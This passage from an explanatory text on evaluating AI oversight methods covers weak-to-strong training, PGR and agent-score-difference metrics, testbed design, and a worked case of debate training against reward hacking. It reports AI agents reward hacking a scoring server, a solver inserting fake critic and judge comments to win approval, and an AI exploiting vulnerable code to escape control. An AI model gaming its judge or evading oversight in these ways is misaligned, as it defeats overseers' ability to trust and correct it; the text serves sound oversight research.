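
The overseer and the strong model need separate training sets. If the overseer labelled examples it had been trained on, it could repeat true labels it had memorised, and the strong model would then be training on ground truth. Near-duplicates split between the two sets cause the same leak, so Burns and colleagues kept all items that shared a question or passage in the same half of the data.

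Burns and colleagues found that using true labels only to decide when to stop training had a large effect. Their strong models often improved at first and then began to learn the overseer's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the step with the best true score closed about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap than stopping according to the overseer's labels. Burns and colleagues call using true labels this way "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method.

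Researchers should set the baselines and the ceiling before they try the technique. The usual baselines are the scores of the overseer, the strong model trained in the ordinary way on the overseer's labels, and the strong model prompted without further training. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on true labels. Baselines need careful tuning, since a poorly tuned one makes any new technique look better than it is. Two of the researchers on the Anthropic experiment spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method closed 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences.

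Finally, researchers apply the technique and score it once. If they instead scored forty variants on a test of 1,000 questions, each with a true accuracy of 75%, the best would score about 78% by luck, assuming the variants' errors were independent. Wen and colleagues kept all the labels out of the environment where their AI agents worked and had a separate server return only scores. They allowed unlimited submissions, which gave the agents more opportunity for reward hacking. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

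### A weaker model in place of the human

Sandwiching with human overseers is slow. Setting up an experiment usually takes weeks, and a participant may need tens of minutes for each question. Researchers therefore often use *artificial sandwiching*, in which a weaker language model replaces the non-expert human. This lets them try a new variant within hours.

The weak model can train on true labels because it represents a person, and people bring some competence to a task from schooling and experience. A small model often lacks that competence, so researchers supply it through this training. The model is still a poor overseer afterwards, because it is too limited to learn the task well and makes mistakes on new examples. The strong model can't train on true labels because it represents a future system working on tasks for which nobody has the answers. If it did, the experiment would measure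 ordinary supervised learning, which won't be available for those tasks.

Artificial sandwiching can also fail to test oversight when both models are ordinary assistants trying to answer correctly, because the weaker one does best by asking the stronger one and accepting its answer. Debate experiments avoid this by instructing one debater to defend a wrong answer. In weak-to-strong training, the difficulty comes from the overseer's mistakes, which the strong model may learn to copy. Small models may not make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

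### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues introduced the usual score for these experiments, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (technique − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the weak overseer answers 60% of the test questions correctly, and the strong model answers 80% correctly after training on true labels. With the technique, the strong model reaches 75%. The technique has gained 15 of the 20 available points, so the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

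A PGR of 0 means the strong model does as well as its overseer, 1 means it matches the ceiling, and a negative value means it does worse than its overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the ceiling as an upper bound for methods that use only weak labels. Scores can still exceed 1 by chance, or because a technique adds something the ceiling model lacked, such as a calculator.

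PGR allows comparisons between tasks with very different raw scores, but a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer vision models. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of the images correctly. The first model had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7% under AlexNet's supervision, for a PGR of 0.58. The second had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%, for a PGR of 0.42. The second model was more accurate but had a lower PGR because the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling was larger.

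### Narrow gaps and sampling error

Dividing by the gap also magnifies measurement error. If the three scores have independent standard errors σ(technique), σ(weak) and σ(ceiling), the standard error of the PGR is approximately

√[σ(technique)² + (1 − PGR)² σ(weak)² + PGR² σ(ceiling)²] / (ceiling − weak baseline)

With 1,000 test questions, the standard error in the example above is about 0.09, so the true PGR could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.9. Now suppose the overseer scores 60%, the ceiling is 62% and the technique reaches 61.5%. The PGR is again 0.75, but its standard error is now about 1, so the result is almost meaningless. The measured ceiling would fall below the weak baseline nearly one time in five. Reducing the error to 0.09 would take more than 100,000 questions. If all the models answer the same questions, some of the error cancels out.

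The same magnification appears in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where an uncertainty of ±0.009 in one model's accuracy became ±0.042 in its PGR, even though the performance gap between the weak and strong models was fairly wide.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran into a much worse case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then tested whether probes could still read the correct answer from a model's internal activity in Bob's prompts. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers set the bottom of the gap, and a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts set the top. On questions about who wrote which book, both scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Because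 the gap was almost zero, dividing by it gave PGRs from −23.80 to 5.38 across the different probing methods.

Mallen and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the raw scores before taking the ratio. Their best probing method recovered 75% of the gap by that calculation. Averaging the method's PGRs on the eleven datasets would have given 27%, because two datasets with narrow gaps would have lowered the average. Burns and colleagues reported medians across language tasks, which also limits the influence of extreme values. Researchers should still publish the three raw scores alongside the ratio, so that readers can see how wide the gap was.

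### What the choice of baseline changes

Measuring from the weak overseer's score, the natural starting point, can credit a technique with what the strong model could already do. Suppose the strong model in the first example scores 72% from a simple prompt, with no training. From there, the technique recovers only 3 of the remaining 8 points, a PGR of 0.38. If a better prompt gets 76%, the technique has made the model worse, although its PGR against the overseer is still 0.75. Burns and colleagues found cases of this in chess, where some strong models trained by much weaker overseers did worse than models of the same size with no such training.

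The technique can also be compared with training the strong model on whatever true labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an *outperforming ratio*, which is the error of that model divided by the error of the model trained on weak labels. A value below 1 means that developers would do better to train the strong model directly on their few true labels. The comparison matters if part of the target domain is easy enough to label reliably, because a technique can have a high PGR and still make worse use of those labels than ordinary training.

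With several overseers, researchers also have to decide how to set the baseline. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* combined the labels of up to five weak models. Its best combination had a PGR of 0.83, compared with 0.51 for a single overseer under the same training method. The study got the 0.83 by calculating a PGR against each weak model and averaging the results. Using the most accurate overseer as the baseline would give a lower figure whenever the overseers differ in accuracy.

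The same problem arises when a technique has two stages. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on OpenAI's weak-to-strong work, suggests collecting human judgements of debates and then training a strong model to generalise from them. Suppose an unaided overseer scores 60%, watching debates raises this to 70%, the trained model reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR of the whole procedure is 0.75, but the training stage closed only half of the gap that remained after the debates. A researcher deciding which stage to improve needs the figure for the training stage alone.

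The ceiling can also shift. Burns and colleagues found that extra training on chatbot conversations, without preference labels, helped the strong model even when it later trained on true labels. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training, because comparing the improved model with the old ceiling would have overstated how much better the weak supervision had become.

### The original experiment and its results by task

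Most of this work follows the design of a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested weak-to-strong training on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer). For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the overseer, another 50,000 for the strong model and 5,000 for testing.

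| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak overseers; often above 0.5 for the largest strong models | Encouraging confident predictions raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 where the gap in size was greatest |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest overseers; above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size, especially for large strong models |
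| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without preference labels added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The largest gain on language tasks came from changing what the strong model trained towards. Ordinary training penalises it for every disagreement with the overseer. Burns and colleagues added a second term that strengthens the model's own predictions:

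loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the overseer's label) + α × (distance from the strong model's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

"Distance" here is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from a target. The weight α rose from 0 to as much as 0.75 early in training, so the model increasingly kept its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the overseer. This made it copy the overseer's mistakes less often. But the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller strong models, and no method worked well on all three kinds of task.

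The weak result on reward modelling matters because that task is the closest of the three to real alignment training. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so a reward model that has learned its overseer's errors passes them on to the chatbot. Burns and colleagues left open why the language tasks went so much better. The reward modelling answer key may be part of the reason, because it records human raters' preferences, which can be inconsistent or mistaken. A PGR of 1 on this task would mean the model predicts the raters' preferences as well as it can, which is different from identifying the better answer.

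The kind of mistake an overseer makes also affects the result. Burns and colleagues created sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different errors, and the PGR varied widely. Random errors did little harm, because the strong model couldn't predict them. In another test, they made the overseer's answers trivial to copy by writing them into the prompts. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. So a model that is as accurate as a human overseer isn't necessarily a fair substitute for one.

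### How later experiments changed the design

Burns and colleagues mostly tested models on the same kind of data used to train them. Wen and colleagues added a second test set for each task that differed from the training data. For chat preferences and mathematics, the second set came from other sources. For coding, it came from the same source, but its problems were harder than the easy and medium ones used in training. A technique that had merely adapted to the training data would be more likely to fail on these second sets.

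In the newer design, Wen and colleagues also tried to remove clues unrelated to correctness. If most of the wrong programs were answers to hard problems, a model could do well by judging difficulty alone, so they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Their agents still found other clues, such as which model had written a program. A high score on hidden labels can therefore come from a pattern in the dataset that won't exist in the target domain.

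Wen and colleagues also allowed a wider range of methods. Some rely little on the weak labels and are mainly meant to draw out knowledge already in the strong model. Others train the strong model to write critiques that help the overseer label more accurately. Most of the baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, which left plenty of room for improvement. Automated researchers later achieved most of that improvement on one of the tasks.

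### Agent score difference

When the technique is a form of debate, researchers usually measure how accurate the judge becomes. Sudhir and colleagues think this is the wrong measure, and explain why with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore be more than 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

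Sudhir and colleagues don't discuss PGR, but the objection also applies to it when the score is the judge's accuracy. If the judge alone gets 60% and the ceiling is 92%, a judge who reaches 90% by blindly trusting the model has a PGR of 0.94, even though that judge would also believe a deceptive model.

They propose measuring how much better an AI does with the judge by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the *agent score difference* (ASD):

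ASD = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*ᶠ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and an AI gains nothing by being honest.

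In a debate where two identical models present their arguments simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, and ASD is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy. The two measures differ for methods such as consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI. Researchers often make that AI defend the wrong answer half the time and use the result as a baseline for debate. Debate easily beats this baseline, because hearing both sides is better than hearing, half the time, only the wrong one.

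Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a variant of ASD without logarithms, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and so runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge scored 1.24 without any help and 1.23 after reading one argument from one AI. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was small for a test of 100 questions. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth made the judge easier to manipulate.

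ASD is the better choice when researchers want to know whether a judge's verdicts would make a good training signal. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score, and ASD measures the difference in score between honest and dishonest arguments. Researchers can also use it to compare methods that give the judge different amounts of information. PGR suits weak-to-strong training better, because there may be no argument to judge and the aim is to measure how well the final model performs. A high ASD doesn't guarantee good answers, because an AI with every incentive to be honest may still be unable to work out the right answer.

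ASD also needs a known true answer and a plausible false one for every question, and models that can argue convincingly for either. Researchers tell a model to defend the false answer and treat the result as a stand-in for real deception, which could be more skilful. Sudhir and colleagues averaged their results over questions. They suggest also looking at the worst cases, because a method that usually favours the truth could still let through the one piece of vulnerable code that an AI needs to copy itself out of a company's control.

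## How hard and how similar the testbed must be

Greenblatt's proposal calls for a testbed domain that is very similar to the target domain in kind and difficulty. Kind and difficulty each cover several quantities that can vary separately. If researchers match only one of these quantities, usually the model's score, they may test the technique on a different problem from the one in the target domain.

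### Measures of difficulty

The model's success rate without the technique limits how much the technique can add. If the model already scores 97%, even a perfect technique can add only three percentage points. If the model almost never succeeds, overseers have hardly any correct answers to recognise, so better oversight can't help much either.

An average score also doesn't show how the successes are spread across problems. Suppose a model scores 60% in both algebra and geometry. In algebra it solves each problem on 60% of its attempts, while in geometry it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. If it makes ten attempts at every problem, nearly every algebra problem will have at least one correct answer. A technique that helps overseers pick the best attempt could then bring the algebra score close to 100%, but it could not raise the geometry score.

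Researchers should separately measure the share of tasks that nobody can solve. In a testbed this share is usually close to zero, because if a task's answer is known, somebody has solved it. A target domain such as alignment theory may contain many questions that no person or current model can answer, and overseers there have to notice when the model lacks the answer.

The overseer's unaided accuracy can mean accuracy at solving tasks or at judging someone else's solutions. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) bases difficulty on judging, rating a task as harder when fewer English speakers can evaluate it. Online chess puzzle ratings instead measure how hard the puzzles are to solve. Judging matters more for oversight, since the overseer starts from the model's answer. Researchers should report accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, because an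 overseer who approves everything, as under OpenTrust, can still have a high overall score.

Researchers can express the gap between model and overseer in percentage points or, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, do, in Elo ratings, which come from chess. The overseer's probability of success is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

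An overseer rated 400 points behind succeeds about one time in eleven. These ratings apply to one task, and general ability doesn't translate directly into them. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a task rises with general ability only within a certain range. Below that range a model can't do the task, and above it more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses. For the same gap in general ability, they estimated that the overseer's chance of success ranged from about one in ten to about one in two, depending on the task.

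The last measure is how much effort it takes to check an answer compared with solving the task. Two hypothetical domains show why this should be measured separately. In timetabling, the model has to fit several hundred exams into a week without clashes. In accident analysis, it has to work out from thousands of pages of logs why a machine failed.

| | Timetabling | Accident analysis |
|---|---|---|
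| Model's success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overseer's success rate at solving tasks alone | 5% | 5% |
| Time a specialist needs to solve a task | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Time needed to check an answer | 10 minutes | 9 hours |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct, with one hour of checking each | 100% | 63% |

An overseer with an hour per answer can check a whole timetable and reject every wrong timetable. In accident analysis, the overseer can check only a ninth of the logs in that time. If errors are equally likely to be anywhere in the logs, the overseer catches about a ninth of the wrong answers. When 40 of 100 answers are wrong, the overseer rejects about 4 of them, so 60 of the 96 accepted answers are correct.

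Debate might help a great deal in accident analysis, because an opposing model could point the overseer to the page that refutes a wrong answer, but it adds nothing in timetabling. A researcher who matched the domains on success rates alone could test debate on timetabling, find no benefit and wrongly discard it.

Matching is harder because some of these quantities are unknown in the target domain. Researchers have to estimate the model's success rate there from indirect evidence, such as how often independent specialists reach the same answer or how often the model repeats its own. Both rates can be high even when the shared or repeated answer is wrong. Checking time is easier to measure, at least for checks overseers already know how to do.

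### Similarity of structure

Domains of equal difficulty can still differ in the patterns a technique might pick up, such as patterns in the overseer's errors. Burns and colleagues found that random errors do little harm, but that a strong model can learn systematic ones. Researchers can check a testbed for systematic errors by training a model to predict where the overseer goes wrong.

The three challenges Canavan and colleagues built into their datasets are also structural differences: salient features other than truth, unbalanced data, and questions without a clear answer. Every method they tested had access to unlabelled examples of the task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pretrained.

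Some methods prompted the model, either with the question alone or with examples it had labelled itself in earlier rounds. Others trained a probe on the model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) appends "yes" and "no" to the same question and searches for a direction in the activity that gives the two versions opposite, confident scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which such pairs differ most. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues also combined many probes into an ensemble and trained one probe on both easy labels and unlabelled data.

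Canavan and colleagues tested salient features by adding one irrelevant feature at a time to GSM8K, a standard benchmark of school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by no more than 5 points, and a different tense by no more than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model.

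Features that occur naturally in the data also caused methods to fail. In the test of factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes sorted political statements mainly by their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether comments on a news site were sexually explicit, every method except prompting with self-labelled examples gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as closely as their explicitness, or more closely. A researcher who used either dataset to choose a method would therefore have picked one that failed on the other.

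Unbalanced data matters because the failures that overseers look for are often rare. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on unbalanced data using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by the probability that it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those training sequences, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

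The effect of label imbalance was also hard to predict. CCS and PCA subtract the average activity from each example, which should remove the information about truth if every example has the same label. On GSM8K, both methods got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data.

For questions without a clear answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that nobody can objectively mark right or wrong. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions. They measured this as

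relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here *G* is the set of scores for the mathematics, *P* is the set for the opinions, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The result is 50% if both sets have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% as the scores for opinions cluster around the mathematics average. Every method that worked without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues found that prompting with self-labelled examples classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

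Ensembles and combined training sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. GSM8K in its usual form, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, contains none of these challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that researchers who validate methods only on such benchmarks will probably get overoptimistic results. They say the same of their own datasets, since a real task could have difficulties that nobody foresaw. Even the command sequences contained an unintended clue, because 58% of the safe ones and none of the malicious ones included a command written by a weaker model.

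These experiments used models from 2024 that answered without written reasoning, so current systems may not show drops of the same size. The design is still useful because researchers can change one property of a testbed to match the target and see whether the technique's score changes.

Researchers should compare results question by question, because an average can hide changes in individual scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved up or down by nearly seven points on average.

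### Generalisation analogies

Clymer and colleagues tried to predict generalisation on a larger scale in 2023. They reasoned that a model that generalises across many known shifts from one kind of data to another is more likely to generalise to tasks that people can't evaluate, and they compared this approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They built 69 such shifts, each a pair of datasets, and trained reward models on one dataset before testing them on the other. The reward models had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%.

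Some shifts were simply large, and the reward models generalized well across many of them. A version of LLaMA-30B trained to judge Python programming answers was 84% accurate on questions about American history. Another version trained on easy visual pattern puzzles scored about 75% on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues call these results misleading, because the same models did badly on shifts designed to expose particular failures. The model trained on Python answers was 59% accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 94% for a model trained directly on those questions. It was 42% accurate when the instructions asked for a wrong answer, compared with 95% after direct training. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

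The reward models had evidently learned something that usually went along with following instructions. They chose the response that was more probable as text on 70% of the test examples, but chose the correct response on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues could not establish why. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the shifts designed to expose failures.

Distance between subjects is therefore a poor guide for choosing a testbed. Moving from programming to history did little harm, while a small change that made following instructions differ from producing probable text did a lot. Accuracy on some targets also rose sharply when just 6 of the 650 training examples came from the target, so a developer who can reliably label even a handful of target cases may do much better than a test without such labels would predict.

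The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models are small by current standards. They could also have done well on every task by imitating human judgement, so the results don't show what happens where human judgement is wrong. Clymer and colleagues did find that results from a 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.90 with those from a 30-billion-parameter model, but all their models were within a factor of ten in size.

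### Trust functions

A more recent weak-to-strong technique transferred well to new data but poorly to a new kind of task. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small neural network, the trust function. It estimates the probability that a weak model's answer is right from the model's internal activity at the end of that answer. The researchers then used it to rate the weak model's answers to new questions, and trained a strong model only on the highest-rated answers.

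They trained the trust function on one large set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. In five of eight pairings of weak and strong models, the resulting student did not differ significantly from one trained on the same number of true labels. In a sixth, the student trained on weak labels was significantly better. In mathematics, the students gained about 90% as much from this training as they would have from true labels. That figure measures improvement over the untrained student rather than over the weak teacher, so it isn't a PGR.

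The trust function distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.92 on the five new multiple-choice sets. A trust function trained on chess moves scored 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the signal depends partly on the format of the task. But the subject changed along with the format, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the drop. Scores also varied within the multiple-choice format, from 1.00 on elementary science questions to 0.76 on questions about social situations.

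The near-perfect results also relied on information that researchers would not have in the target domain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true labels to count how many multiple-choice answers the weak model had got right, and kept that many, up to a limit of 2,000. If researchers set this number too high, wrong answers enter the training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the labels only to set the number, and they suggest estimating a cutoff from a small labelled sample instead.

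The technique may also need a target domain with enough easy tasks. In chess, the trust function favoured easier puzzles, those with lower ratings. To see how much this mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly chosen puzzles with the same spread of ratings as the ones it favoured. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, matching the ratings alone raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function. Matching did not help the two largest students. A smaller student might therefore lose much of the benefit in a target domain with few easy tasks.

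### Why adding domains isn't enough

Testing a technique in many domains may not replace matching the testbed to the target domain in detail. Reynolds, writing about AI benchmarks in general, argues that adding domains does not by itself justify extending a result to untested ones.

The argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. But suppose "grue" describes things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date also fits the claim that all emeralds are grue, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. Examining more emeralds before the date can't show which claim is right.

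Suppose debate improves judges' accuracy in mathematics, programming and physics. This result would fit both the hypothesis that debate helps with hard questions in general and the hypothesis that it helps only when an argument breaks down into steps that a judge can check one at a time. Adding chemistry calculations wouldn't distinguish between these hypotheses. Greenblatt's cross-validation over domains is therefore useful only to the extent that the domains differ in properties that might affect the technique.

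Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones "projectible" if the evidence justifies it. The term applies to individual inferences, so a benchmark isn't projectible in itself. Reynolds also warns that two justified inferences don't always combine into a justified chain. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in a research tool's drafts. The tool could still omit an essential case from a fifth of its drafts, because neither test measured omissions.

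The same can happen in oversight research. One experiment might show that debate helps language-model judges with physics, and another that human and language-model judges perform alike on reading comprehension. Together they don't establish that debate helps human judges with physics. Reynolds proposes comparing five things whenever two results are combined: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Here the two results cover different populations of cases, so anyone combining them needs evidence that the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

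One reply is that science often extends results beyond the cases studied, and that a prediction made in advance and confirmed in a new domain is evidence. Reynolds allows for this, treating replication under new conditions as a test of whether a regularity holds and accepting that evidence from limited tests can accumulate, but rules out extending the result automatically.

A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence for a hypothesis when the rival hypothesis made that result less likely. Suppose researchers test debate on diagnosing illnesses from case histories, where a later biopsy gives the answer but no single step of the argument settles it. If debate has a 90% chance of helping under the general hypothesis and a 20% chance under the step-by-step hypothesis, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the general hypothesis by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. For chemistry calculations, the chances might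 be 90% and 85%, and a success would multiply the odds by only 1.06.

Researchers also have to state their prediction, and what would count as failure, before they see the result. Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that requires 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of its final memos have defects. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which meets the requirement. Two defects give 3.11%, which leaves the question unresolved. A firm that chose its limit afterwards could call either result a success. Evaluators can also make a failed claim look successful by narrowing it to the cases that passed, so they need to test any narrower claim on new data.

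### A checklist for judging a match

Researchers can make these comparisons before they run a test. If they find a mismatch, they should change the testbed or limit the prediction to targets that match.

| What to compare | In the testbed domain | In the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | Score the model without the technique, over several attempts at each task | Estimate from agreement among specialists and among the model's attempts |
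| Tasks nobody can solve | Add some unanswerable questions and see whether confidence falls | Ask specialists which questions they can't settle |
| Overseer's unaided accuracy | Measure it separately on right and wrong answers | Plant flaws and count how many the overseer finds |
| Gap between model and overseer | Check that neither is at floor or ceiling on the task | Estimate from the overseer's and model's results on the easiest tasks, which people can label |
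| Cost of checking | Divide checking time by solving time | Time specialists on a sample of tasks |
| Overseer's errors | See whether a model can predict them | List the mistakes that overseers are known to share |
| Features that compete with truth | Add a misleading cue and compare answers item by item | Look for cues such as length, political leaning or an authority's opinion |
| Rarity of failures | Repeat the test with failures as rare as in the target | Estimate the rate from past incidents |
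| Format of the task | Change the format while keeping the subject the same | Note whether answers are choices, calculations or open-ended arguments |
| Evidence from other domains | Write down a prediction that a rival hypothesis would get wrong, then test it on an unused domain | Name the property that the unused domain shares with the target |

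## A worked case: debate training tested on mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems with known answers to test debate as a training method. They started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a version of RLHF in which a language model judge replaces the human rater. RLAIF suits tasks that no program can grade and no person has time to read. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. They wanted to know whether adding a critic to argue against each answer would prevent this.

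### The setup

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.70% of the validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that but overtook the judge after a little training.

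| Variant | What the judge reads | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The solution | The judge's votes |
| Debate | The solution and a critique | The judge's votes |
| Debate with rebuttal | The solution, a critique and the solver's reply | The judge's votes |
| Ceiling | Nothing | A program that compares the final answer with the true one |

In the debate variants, one model plays both solver and critic, and training improves it in both roles. The judge votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The solver and critic can reason privately at any length, but critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words are penalised.

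The critic only serves to improve the training signal. As Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, developers would keep the solver's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. The main score is therefore the solver's accuracy, not the judge's.

Kenton and colleagues trained only the ceiling model on the true answers. They trained the other models without them, as in weak-to-strong experiments, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, such as open-ended research or summarising the record of a long coding session. Keeping the answers out of training also let them check independently whether a higher reward meant better mathematics.

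### What the hidden answers revealed

In the baseline run, accuracy measured against the true answers rose to an early peak and then declined, while the judge's approval, and therefore the reward, kept rising. The run looks like a success if it is judged only by its reward.

The judge's verdicts also became less informative. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

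MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.53. The solver then becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC drops to 0.20.

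Transcripts from the baseline show how the solver did it. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The solver counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile and answered 2⁷ = 128. It had assumed that letter 9 comes first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. With *k* of letters 1 to 7 left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704.

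Below this solution, the solver added comments written as if by a critic and a judge, including a remark that the critic could find no flaws, although the baseline has no critic. The judge accepted the answer. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

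With debate, the reward rose more slowly and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy took more training to peak, but it reached a higher level and stayed there.

That stability matters most in a target domain, where developers see only the reward. The baseline's reward gives them no reason to stop, so they would probably train past the peak and deploy a worse model without knowing it. With debate, it matters less when they stop, and Kenton and colleagues consider this more valuable in practice than the higher peak.

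Scoring the model on new problems would not expose the hacking either, unless someone knew the answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, everything happened faster, and the ceiling model's gains carried over to new problems much less well than before. The drop was smaller for the baseline's gains in reward. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few tasks with a hackable judge could teach a model to hack on many others.

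### One result, two scores

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for the ceiling. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between baseline and ceiling, a PGR of about 0.45.

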